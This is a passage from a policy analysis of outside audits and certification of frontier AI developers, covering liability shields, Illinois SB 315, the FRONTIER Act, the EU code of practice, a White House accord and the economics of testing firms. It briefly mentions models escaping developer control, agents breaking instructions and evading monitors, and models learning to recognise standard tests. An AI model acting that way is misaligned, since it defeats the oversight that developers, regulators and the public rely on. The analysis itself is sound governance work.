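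The evidence rule does not apply to a developer that acted recklessly, misled the tester about something important, or failed to make a correction that the tester required. OLR's (2026) analysis of the replacement bill takes this to mean that such a developer cannot use its verification as evidence at all. The wording is less clear, because the rule that "shall not apply" both permits developers to use a verification in private lawsuits and bans them from using it against the state. A reckless developer could argue that it has escaped the ban. OLR's reading makes more sense, but the judge would have to decide whether Larch was reckless before the jury could hear about the verification, even though Larch's recklessness may be what the trial is about.

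### The case for a shield

Supporters argue that developers need an incentive to seek voluntary certification. A frontier developer that hires a tester pays a fee, gives up staff time, exposes trade secrets and risks a bad report. Protection from lawsuits could easily be worth more than all of that. Pillsbury, a law firm that advises AI companies, told clients in 2025 that certification under SB 813 could be a "strategic asset" because it would reduce their legal risk and improve their reputation.

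The second argument is that a certificate would give developers certainty. Negligence law requires reasonable care, but nobody knows what that means for a frontier model until a jury decides, perhaps years after the release. Larch might spend two weeks on red teaming and learn in court that it should have spent six. If a competent body had set the standard beforehand, Larch would know what to do and could spend on safeguards what it would otherwise spend on lawyers. A group of academics and civil society experts made a version of this argument in support of SB 813, saying that AI changes too fast for ordinary agencies and that developers need legal clarity.

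The case for protection is strongest for harms that lawsuits deter poorly. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, the victims might never trace the attack to the model, and the damages could exceed everything the developer owned. The threat of a lawsuit would then do little to make the developer careful, so the public would lose little by giving up that threat in exchange for a good test. But SB 813's shield also covered ordinary injuries, where victims can identify the developer and the developer can afford to pay.

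Two industry lobby groups, the Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, opposed the 2025 bill even though it would have protected their members from most injury claims. The chamber complained that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" had no objective meaning, and both groups said that industry would have too little influence over the private bodies. If developers can't predict what they will have to do to get this protection, it may attract them less than its supporters think.

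### The case against

If a certificate shields a developer from lawsuits, the injured person bears the loss from the developer's mistake. The Senate Judiciary Committee raised this objection and argued that a shield would also cause more mistakes, because a certified developer has little financial reason to look for new dangers or do more than the certifier requires. A company that buys the model has a reason not to look for dangers at all. Under the 2025 bill, a company could lose a lawsuit only by causing harm on purpose, and it is easier to accuse a company of that if it knew about the danger.

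The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent plaintiffs, argued that a shield was unnecessary. Courts already let a company show that it followed industry standards, so if a certifier's standards are good, a developer that meets them has a strong defence. The shield changes the verdict mainly when the standards are poor or the developer was careless in a way the certifier missed. This argument is strong, but it understates the risk to a careful developer, which can spend millions of dollars on a case it eventually wins, or lose because the jury makes a mistake.

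Legal protection also makes lenient certifiers more attractive to developers. Under SB 813's original defence, a certificate from any designated body defeated the claim, so Larch would have had no legal reason to pay for a strict tester. The committee warned of a "race to the bottom" among certifiers. It also doubted that the Attorney General could supervise them, since the bill provided for little more than an annual report and each certifier's audit of its own independence.

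The bill's sponsor, Fathom, had an interest in the outcome. It told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations were qualified to become certifiers, and that it was one of them. Three consumer and technology groups that opposed the bill said it was unclear whether anyone else in the country could meet the requirements. They also read the bill as requiring the Attorney General to designate at least one certifier even if no applicant was good enough.

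The same groups asked McNerney to remove the shield, and he did. Consumer groups, plaintiffs' lawyers and industry had all opposed the bill in 2025. By July 2026, after the shield was removed, only business groups remained on the Assembly committee's list of opponents, and privacy and child safety organisations had joined the supporters.

A rule that treats the certificate as evidence gives developers a reason to choose a good tester, which a shield would remove. Larch has to persuade a jury that its tester was good, and the patient's lawyers will hire an expert to argue that it wasn't. They can demand the tester's records and ask why it stopped after two weeks. The lawsuit becomes a kind of back-check by people who gain from finding leniency. It happens only after someone has been hurt, and only if the victim can afford to sue or finds a lawyer willing to take the risk, but neither California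 nor Connecticut requires any other check of a tester's individual verdicts.

A legal shield for certified developers would be easier to justify if an agency assigned the testers, so that developers could not choose a lenient one, and rechecked their work. Exceptions for recklessness and for misleading the tester, like Connecticut's, would also help. SB 813 offered developers the shield without any of these safeguards.

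### Would anyone buy a certificate with little legal weight?

The legal value of a certificate can be very different under the two approaches. Suppose Larch has a 10 per cent chance each year of facing a lawsuit worth $200 million and would lose half the time. Its expected cost is:

0.1 × 0.5 × $200 million = $10 million a year

A full shield saves Larch the whole $10 million. If a certificate is only evidence, and lowers Larch's chance of losing from 50 to 45 per cent, it saves $1 million. Brundage and his colleagues estimate that a limited audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a moderately thorough one $1 million or more. If Larch considered only the legal savings, it might buy the limited audit but would have little reason to buy the more thorough one.

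The audit might also find a flaw that Larch can't fix before the release. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of this, and that the report would then raise Larch's chance of losing a lawsuit to 80 per cent. Its average chance of losing is now:

0.9 × 45 per cent + 0.1 × 80 per cent = 48.5 per cent

The expected saving falls to $300,000, about the price of the cheapest audit. Larch could avoid the problem by delaying the release until it had fixed the flaw, which is what the public would want. But a company that expects to release on schedule whatever the tester finds is legally safer without a report.

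Companies have reasons to hire a tester besides legal protection. CIO Dive reports that many businesses already have outside firms audit their AI systems voluntarily. The Senate Judiciary Committee thought the trust of customers and government purchasers might be enough of a reward. This seems plausible for a small company selling software to hospitals that may not have heard of it, but less so for frontier developers, whom customers already know and whose models METR and others already test without a state designation. OpenAI welcomed California's laws but said it would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments.

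Few frontier developers are therefore likely to hire an IVO just because it might help them in court. A California designation would be worth much more if laws elsewhere required developers to hire a qualified auditor, as Illinois will from 2028, and accepted the designation as proof of quality.

Connecticut will provide the first direct evidence. Its department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, when it will have been running for 15 months. Researchers at the University of Connecticut will design the evaluation and may count how many companies took part. Low participation might mean the reward was too small, or only that the department was slow to approve the testers.

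## Which laws require outside audits, and what must the auditors check?

Larch, the hypothetical developer, promises in its frontier AI framework to have two biologists test every new model for a week, and to hold back any model that gives them substantial help with a weapon. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether Larch kept that promise by finding out whether the biologists came, whether they had the full week, and whether managers acted on the results. An assessment of adequacy covers whether two biologists and one week are enough to protect the public, so Larch could pass the audit and still fail the assessment.

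Compliance is easier to judge than adequacy, because most of the evidence for it is in logs and emails. Adequacy depends on expert judgement, so companies have more room to look for an auditor who will give them the verdict they want.

But a law that requires auditors to check only compliance gives developers a reason to promise less. Suppose a competitor promises ten biologists for ten weeks but gives them only nine weeks. Its auditor has to report a deviation, while Larch gets a clean report for a much weaker test. Anyone who reads both frameworks can see that the competitor was more careful, but a customer who reads only the audit summaries might choose Larch.

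Illinois is the only American state that requires outside audits of frontier developers, and the auditors check compliance. A bill in Congress would also require auditors to assess adequacy for the largest companies.

### Illinois SB 315

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act closely follows the definitions and thresholds in California's SB 53, which applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

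Illinois's main addition to the requirements in California and New York is an outside audit. A frontier developer that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the yearly audits start in 2028.

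According to the legislative summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a framework must cover how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, protects its models from theft, governs itself, uses outside evaluators, and handles risks from models that only its own staff use. The auditor checks whether the developer does what the framework describes. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* adds that the auditor must assess whether internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. A bold auditor might count weak commitments as gaps, but a more cautious one could report only commitments the developer has broken.

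The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, and send them to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

The ban on financial interests would stop an auditor from owning shares in Larch, but Larch would still choose the auditor and pay its fee. Illinois has no list of approved auditors, so Larch could hire any firm it considered qualified, and the state could object only afterwards.

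Only the Attorney General can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The law requires developers to carry out their frameworks, so an audit can supply evidence for a penalty. However, a developer doesn't need a clean audit to release a model.

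Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law as a move from describing safety practices to demonstrating that they work as intended. That is an improvement, because until now readers of a safety framework have mostly had to trust the developer.

### The FRONTIER Act's two audits

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress on 23 July 2026. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require compliance audits of large developers and add an assessment of adequacy for very large ones. It uses the same computing threshold as California and then sorts developers by their revenue and spending over the preceding 36 months:

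- A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A very large developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them.

The bill would cover some companies that Illinois leaves out. If Larch each year earns $20 million and spends $400 million of its investors' money on AI development, it will have earned $60 million and spent $1.2 billion after three years. It would then be a large developer under the bill, although its yearly revenue is far below Illinois's $500 million threshold.

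Each large developer would have to publish a framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. The auditor would get unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The auditor's report would have to describe any material departure from the framework and the reasons for it, and assess whether senior staff had the power to enforce the framework. The developer would then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, as in Illinois.

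The penalties could be much higher than in Illinois because each day of a violation can be fined separately, up to $1 million. If Larch ignored its own framework for 90 days, it could owe up to $90 million.

A very large developer would also have to hire an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and responses to known risks were adequate, including for models that only employees use. It would report at least every six months and send each report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't read a bad report first and withhold it.

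These assessments would start slowly. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the department would have until late December to write the licensing rules. If it licensed the first IVO in March 2028, very large developers would have until March 2029 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until September 2029. A developer that kept releasing a model every two months would release about 13 between the bill becoming law and that report.

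Every very large developer's time to comply also starts running as soon as the department licenses one IVO that can accept a client. If that IVO could take only one client, the other developers might be unable to comply in time. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on how many IVOs hold licences, whether they can meet demand, and how independent they are. Congress could change the deadline in response, but the bill doesn't extend it automatically.

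### How much protection is adequate?

Under the bill, a developer's precautions are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The harm counts only if the model caused it in one of a few ways, such as by helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

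One way to apply the standard is to put everything in dollars. Suppose a model brings benefits of $20 billion a year and could contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the yearly chance of the disaster is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $1 billion and the precautions are adequate. At 1 in 100 the expected loss is $10 billion, so the model still passes, although many people would find that risk alarming. It fails only when the chance rises above 1 in 50:

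0.02 × $1 trillion = $20 billion

This calculation allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. The result also depends on a probability that nobody can measure directly. Two honest IVOs could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence if one estimated that probability at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 1 in 30.

The bill would let each IVO propose its own methods for this calculation, but the department could license an IVO only after finding every part of its plan adequate. Public officials would have more control than under Ball's plan, which lets each private body set its own standard. Fathom (2026) praises the bill for setting one public standard for both developers and IVOs. But private firms would still estimate the risks and benefits, and those estimates would largely determine who met the standard.

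### Conflicts of interest and lawsuits against testers

For compliance audits, the bill would bar the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and would ban fees that depend on the result. It doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the joint business group run by Anthropic and Accenture would count.

The Commerce Department would write the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs. An IVO would have to disclose its funding and show that it is independent of the AI industry, even though its main customers would be very large AI developers. The department would have to decide how much of an IVO's income could come from one developer, and whether free credits like those OpenAI gave METR compromise a tester's independence.

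Developers would still choose their IVOs, but the bill has two checks that California's and Connecticut's laws lack. First, the department could order a new assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an earlier one. Second, it would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make, so it would have a strong reason to report problems in writing.

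The bill weakens another check by protecting licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. The only exception is for deaths or serious injuries caused by an IVO's wilful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If an IVO deliberately hid a flaw and the model then caused a $5 billion blackout that injured nobody, the owners of the damaged property could not sue the IVO.

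Without the protection, few firms would apply for a licence, because one mistake could bankrupt them, and a testing firm worth a few million dollars couldn't pay for a catastrophe anyway. But Hadfield and Clark partly blame a similar shield for the poor credit ratings before 2008. Limiting damages instead would have kept some of the threat of a lawsuit. The bill doesn't extend the protection to developers, so victims could still sue them under ordinary state law.

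### What happens after a bad assessment?

If an IVO tells a very large developer that its new model's safeguards are too weak and recommends retraining the model, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion of that response. Within 30 days of getting the original report, the developer must send the department a summary of the findings and the IVO's opinion, and publish a redacted version of the report.

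The developer would break the law if it missed these deadlines or lied in its response. But the bill doesn't list refusing the IVO's advice as a violation that carries a penalty. Regulations might make some corrections compulsory, but it isn't clear how the department would punish a developer that didn't make them. In ordinary cases, the pressure to follow the advice would come mainly from publicity.

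An IVO that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. In such an emergency, the Secretary could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, with or without a report from an IVO. Anthropic's framework, by contrast, would let policymakers bar an agency from acting on its own assessment.

A provisional order could take effect when the developer received it and last up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing within the first ten days, and the Secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request. A final order could last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on new findings. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The bill would also prevent the president and other federal officials from stopping a model on these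 grounds in any other way.

Fathom wants the government to have more tools for closing gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". This is a fair criticism of the gap between publicity and an emergency order, but the emergency power may be broader than its name suggests. The bill defines an imminent risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, which could cover a dangerous model in use today even if no disaster was close. Courts would probably have to decide how far the power reaches.

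### Europe's code and the White House accord

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, provides for outside tests of the model itself. Developers sign the code voluntarily, as a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk and so needs the strictest safeguards.

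Under the code, signatories test these models for serious risks and also have qualified independent evaluators test them. A developer can skip the outside evaluation only if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is sensible while testers are scarce, but it can leave a new model with no outside test.

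The code also has developers themselves review whether they follow their frameworks and whether those frameworks are adequate. They report to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

Developers can decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, but the AI Act still binds them, so they must find another way to show that they comply. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

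The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 creates no new legal requirements, Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Under the accord, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI promised four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

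The external auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Suppose Larch builds a monitor meant to catch 60 per cent of agents that break their instructions. If it catches 60 per cent, it is operating as intended, and the auditor doesn't have to say whether missing the other 40 per cent is acceptable.

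Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. The companies will meet to agree on standards, which might make their audits easier to compare but would also let them decide how strict to be. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord does say that it may make sense to turn its steps into law as the technology develops.

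| Rule, and status in December 2026 | Who is covered | Who audits | What the auditor must decide | What the public sees | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315: signed; audits begin in 2028 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue the previous year | An independent firm that the developer hires | Whether the developer follows its framework | A summary and redacted report | Penalties of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
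| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit: not enacted | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | An independent firm that the developer hires | Whether the developer follows its framework | A summary and redacted report | Penalties of up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, assessment of adequacy: not enacted | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | A licensed IVO that the developer hires | Whether the developer's precautions are adequate | A summary and redacted report; the department can review the redactions | Publicity; an emergency order if the risk is imminent |
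| EU code of practice: in use, voluntary | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | A qualified independent evaluator | How dangerous the model is | A summary, where necessary | The developer must reduce unacceptable risks; fines are possible under the AI Act |
| White House accord: signed, voluntary | The six companies that signed | An external auditor or evaluator that the company works with | Whether controls operate as intended | Nothing required | The company's board committee sees that problems are fixed |

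### Cost, delay and secrets

Audit fees would be small relative to what these companies spend on AI. A developer that only just qualified as large under the FRONTIER Act would spend about $333 million a year on AI. A moderately thorough audit at $1 million, the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate, would add 0.3 per cent to that. For a company at the threshold for very large developers, even a $5 million assessment would add only 0.15 per cent. These figures exclude the developer's own staff time, which could cost more than the auditor's fee.

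The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. It is not evidence about the cost of an audit, because it covers state AI laws in general and dates from November 2025, before Illinois passed its audit requirement.

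CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, also argues that differing state rules weigh most heavily on small businesses. That concern is reasonable for AI laws that apply to everyone, but the audit rules exempt small companies. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin defends the FRONTIER Act, which he cosponsors, as covering only a handful of companies.

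Routine audits should cause little delay to product releases, because neither Illinois law nor the FRONTIER Act makes developers wait for an auditor's approval before releasing a model. An emergency order could cause a much longer delay. A 45-day suspension is three-quarters of the usual two months between releases, and the Secretary could impose it before completing the full technical assessment. The bill protects developers through a hearing, time limits, and a requirement that the Secretary show adequate evidence.

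The opposite complaint is that audits come too late. A yearly audit might cover six models, some of which customers had already stopped using. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by requiring an IVO to report within seven days if new information invalidates its earlier approval.

Sharing information is a more serious drawback. An auditor could leak trade secrets, and foreign spies would want to steal the sensitive reports that the Commerce Department would hold on every leading developer. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer restrict compliance auditors' note-taking and require them to work on its premises. The Act also requires secure handling of the reports and exempts the IVOs' reports from public records requests.

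An auditor that can't take notes will struggle to compare an engineer's statements with logs it sees days later, and a second auditor will have less to check. The bill is stricter about the limits that developers place on IVOs. Those limits must be reasonable and narrowly tailored, and an IVO must report any important limit on its access. If those rules work for the most sensitive assessments, they would probably work for compliance audits too.

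### Should federal law replace state audits?

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a wider discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in early June. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years and extended a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that it would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law.

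Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In a letter on 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states opposed the three-year freeze. They warned that technology companies would use it in court to strike down state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

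The sponsors then moved the provisions on frontier models into a separate bill (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Its override of state law was narrower but no longer had a time limit. Under the July text published by the House, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports, or disclosure of catastrophic risks. They could still enforce general laws, protect children, and regulate how other companies use AI.

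The clause applies to enforcing laws as well as adopting them, so it would probably stop Illinois from enforcing its audit requirement, although a court would have to decide what "new" means. Some companies could then avoid audits. For example, a developer that earned $600 million last year and spent $900 million on AI over three years would need an audit in Illinois but fall below the federal spending threshold.

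Schruers wants one standard that a company can follow in all 50 states. The case for this is stronger for audits than for many other rules, because Larch has one framework and gains little from paying several auditors to check it. But one auditor could write reports for several states if their requirements were similar.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he objects to a three-year freeze because "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The three-year limit comes from the June draft, but his objection applies even more strongly to a ban with no end date. At the same event, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a nonprofit, argued that Congress should match the strongest state protections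 instead of removing them.

Under the July bill, states would lose the power to write stricter rules than the federal ones. In return, a state attorney general could choose to receive developers' reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules, even if federal officials were reluctant to act.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Illinois could then keep auditing the developer that falls below the federal threshold. In other cases it may be hard to tell which law is more protective, for example if a state required more frequent audits but accepted less qualified auditors. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide.

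According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the revised bill would also require audits and disclosures about AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. By the end of November she had not released the full text.

Any bill that this Congress does not pass will lapse in early January 2027, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats won both houses in November, but their 56 Senate seats are short of the 60 votes normally needed to end debate, and President Trump could veto the bill. A reintroduced bill that appeals only to Democrats is therefore unlikely to become law.

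Illinois's audits will begin in 2028 unless Congress or a court intervenes. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. Butler argues that the president has no authority to eliminate these laws. In Colorado, the legislature rewrote the state's AI law before any court ruled on a challenge to it.

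## Can a handful of developers support a competitive market of testers?

Schmidt expected demand to grow enough to support competing testing firms. Demand depends on how many developers have to buy tests and how much testing each one buys. The amount each developer buys could grow quickly, but the number of developers is small, and the laws of 2026 do little to increase it.

### Counting the buyers

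Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* counts only three models above SB 53's thresholds. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, says "roughly five companies" would have to hire a licensed IVO.

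These are mostly the same companies, so the counts can't be added together. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), New York's law has the same scope as California's, apart from a few extra qualifiers, and Illinois closely followed California's thresholds. If New York added an audit requirement like Illinois's, Larch, the hypothetical developer, could probably satisfy both states with much the same audit.

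Testers may gain customers as more AI companies pass the revenue thresholds. *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's Best*, by Daniel King, proposes applying the bill's strictest requirements to any frontier developer that passes either the spending or the revenue threshold. As the bill is written, a research company could spend well over $10 billion on AI and avoid those requirements because it had no revenue yet. The change might add a few customers, but testers would still have far fewer than an ordinary accounting firm.

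### What it costs to run a testing firm

Skilled staff are scarce. A firm that tests models on biology needs scientists who can judge whether a model's advice would work, and engineers who can get the model to give it. Developers recruit the same engineers and can offer them shares as well as a salary. King expects former engineers from AI companies, insurance veterans and experts from government safety institutes to set up testing firms. But an engineer who left Larch with shares might have to sell them before testing its models. Each expert who leaves a safety institute also makes it harder for government to check the private testers.

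Computing costs depend on how rare a failure the tester wants to rule out. If one run of a long task costs $50, the 3,000 failure-free runs needed to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 would cost $150,000, and ruling out a rate above 1 in a million would cost $150 million. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. A firm that refused such gifts would have to charge someone for the computing.

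Testers also have to store what they learn securely. Under the FRONTIER Act, as published by the House of Representatives, an IVO would have to keep its unredacted reports and supporting material for at least five years. A firm with 20 employees could therefore hold detailed evidence about the weaknesses of several leading models.

Liability insurance is another cost, because the bill protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes but doesn't protect the firms that carry out compliance audits. Larch could still sue an IVO that leaked its trade secrets.

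Suppose a firm employs 20 researchers at $400,000 each a year, including benefits and taxes, and spends $2 million on computing and $2 million on security, insurance and administration. It would need $12 million a year. If six developers each bought one moderately thorough audit a year at $1 million, the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate, they would spend $6 million, half of what a single firm needs.

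Four such firms would need $48 million a year, or $8 million from each of the six developers. That is still a tiny share of what very large developers spend on AI, so they could afford several competing firms. Whether developers would pay for that many depends mainly on how much testing the law requires. Schmidt could be right about the size of the market, but the testers would be competing for six customers.

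### Six buyers and four testers

Suppose the six developers pay equal fees and each hires one of four general testers. Two testers might have two clients each and the other two might have one each. A tester that loses a client would lose half or all of its income. Unequal fees can make this worse. If a tester gets $8 million from Larch and $2 million from another developer, it loses 80 per cent of its income when Larch leaves. It still has to pay its researchers and its rent while it looks for another client, and the other developers may already have testers.

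Larch doesn't have to threaten a firm in this position, because the firm's managers can work out for themselves what losing Larch's business would mean. Larch can also bargain down the fee, since the firm would rather accept a low price than lay off staff. The firm may then test less to offset the lower fee. If the firm becomes known as difficult, all its potential clients could hear about it within a few weeks.

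King argues that competition and the threat of losing a licence will produce good work, because no developer wants an IVO known for being slow or incompetent, or one that charges more. But thorough testing is often slow and expensive, and a testing firm with only six possible clients could feel more pressure to be quick and cheap than to find faults.

Testers could have more clients if they specialised by risk, as Schmidt expected. If four firms each covered a different danger, every developer would have to hire all four. Each firm would have six clients, but also a monopoly. The table shows what happens when more firms test for the same danger, assuming they divide the six developers equally.

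| Firms testing for one danger | Clients per firm | Income a firm loses with one client |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 17 per cent |
| 2 | 3 | 33 per cent |
| 3 | 2 | 50 per cent |
| 6 | 1 | 100 per cent |

Because there are so few buyers, more competition makes each tester more dependent on each client. Developers have a choice only if at least two firms test for the same danger, and with two firms, one client already provides a third of a firm's income. Firms could reduce this dependence by finding customers other than the frontier companies, or by signing contracts that a developer can't cancel for several years.

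### Can a regulator afford to withdraw a licence?

Suppose four general testers can each handle two developers at a time, and six developers need testing. If the regulator withdraws one licence, the remaining three firms have just enough room for all six developers. If it withdraws another, two developers have no tester. Even after the first withdrawal, the clients of the firm that lost its licence would have to wait while their new testers learned their systems.

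The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to revoke an IVO's licence for any of several reasons, including that advances in technology have made its methods obsolete. Testers may well use similar methods, so one advance could affect several of them at once. For example, if new models learned to recognise all the standard tests, the department might have to revoke several licences just when it most needed good testers. It would then have a strong reason not to find the methods obsolete. The bill's section on IVOs doesn't give a developer extra time to replace an IVO that loses its licence, although the department's rules might.

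Spare capacity among testing firms would make it easier to remove a bad tester, but it would also make it easier for a developer to leave a strict one, because a developer can switch only if another firm has room. A regulator that assigned testers to developers could keep some spare capacity without giving developers this option.

A shortage of testers could also delay new models. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a commentary critical of the FRONTIER Act, compares this risk to a bridge inspection system with three qualified firms and nine-month waits, where the shortage has the same effect as a ban. This exaggerates the bill's effect, because developers would not need an IVO's approval before releasing a model. The comparison does fit schemes that require models to pass testing before release, such as the later stage of the Hassabis plan.

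Under a scheme like that, six developers that each released a model every two months would need 36 tests a year for each danger. If a test takes four weeks, one team can do about 12 a year, so three biology teams could barely keep up. Developers that finished their models in the same month would still have to queue.

### Britain's billion-pound assurance market

Estimates of the market for AI assurance make the supply of testers look much healthier. AI assurance covers any service or tool for measuring and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a study by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, counted 524 firms supplying it in the UK. They employed about 12,600 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy. (Value added is roughly a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms.)

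DSIT expected the market to reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at the previous five years' rate of about 18 per cent a year. Ten months later, its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gave a figure of £18.8 billion, which would require growth of about 30 per cent a year. For the higher figure, DSIT assumed that Britain would remove the barriers to widespread use of AI, so it is an estimate of what is possible rather than a forecast.

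Little of this market is frontier testing. The suppliers mostly sell advice, training, and tools for assessing AI systems, and the specialised firms' main customers include banks and drug companies. A typical job might be checking whether a bank's lending software discriminates against women. When DSIT surveyed business leaders, 98 per cent were familiar with risk assessments but only 35 per cent with red teaming.

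Many of the suppliers aren't independent testers either. Of the 524 firms, 225 were AI developers and only 84 specialised in assurance. The other 215 either had several lines of business or had built assurance tools for their own use of AI. The 84 specialists added £0.36 billion, an average of about £4 million each. The figures leave out nonprofits, which do much of the testing of frontier models.

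The broad market also includes firms that certify companies' AI management systems against an international standard. UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, is developing accreditation for these firms. Such a firm might check that a hospital keeps proper records of its AI systems, but it wouldn't need staff who could tell whether a model's advice on growing a virus was correct.

The broad market could still help frontier testing by training people and giving testers other income. But the average British assurance worker added only about £80,000 in value, which had to cover pay and profit. A firm with that much value added per worker would struggle to hire the engineers whom frontier developers want.

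### Britain's plan to improve supply

DSIT's 2025 roadmap says that independent firms make up a relatively small part of the British market and face four barriers to growth. The quality of their services is unclear, qualified staff are hard to find, clients withhold information, and too little money goes into new methods. Auditors may need to understand machine learning, law and the industry they are examining, but no recognised course teaches all three, so firms mostly train people themselves.

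DSIT considered three ways to improve quality:

- certify or register individual professionals
- certify the methods that testers use
- accredit the testing firms

It chose to start with individuals. It thought that certifying methods might suggest agreement where experts still disagree, and that accrediting firms would not help much yet because too few standards existed.

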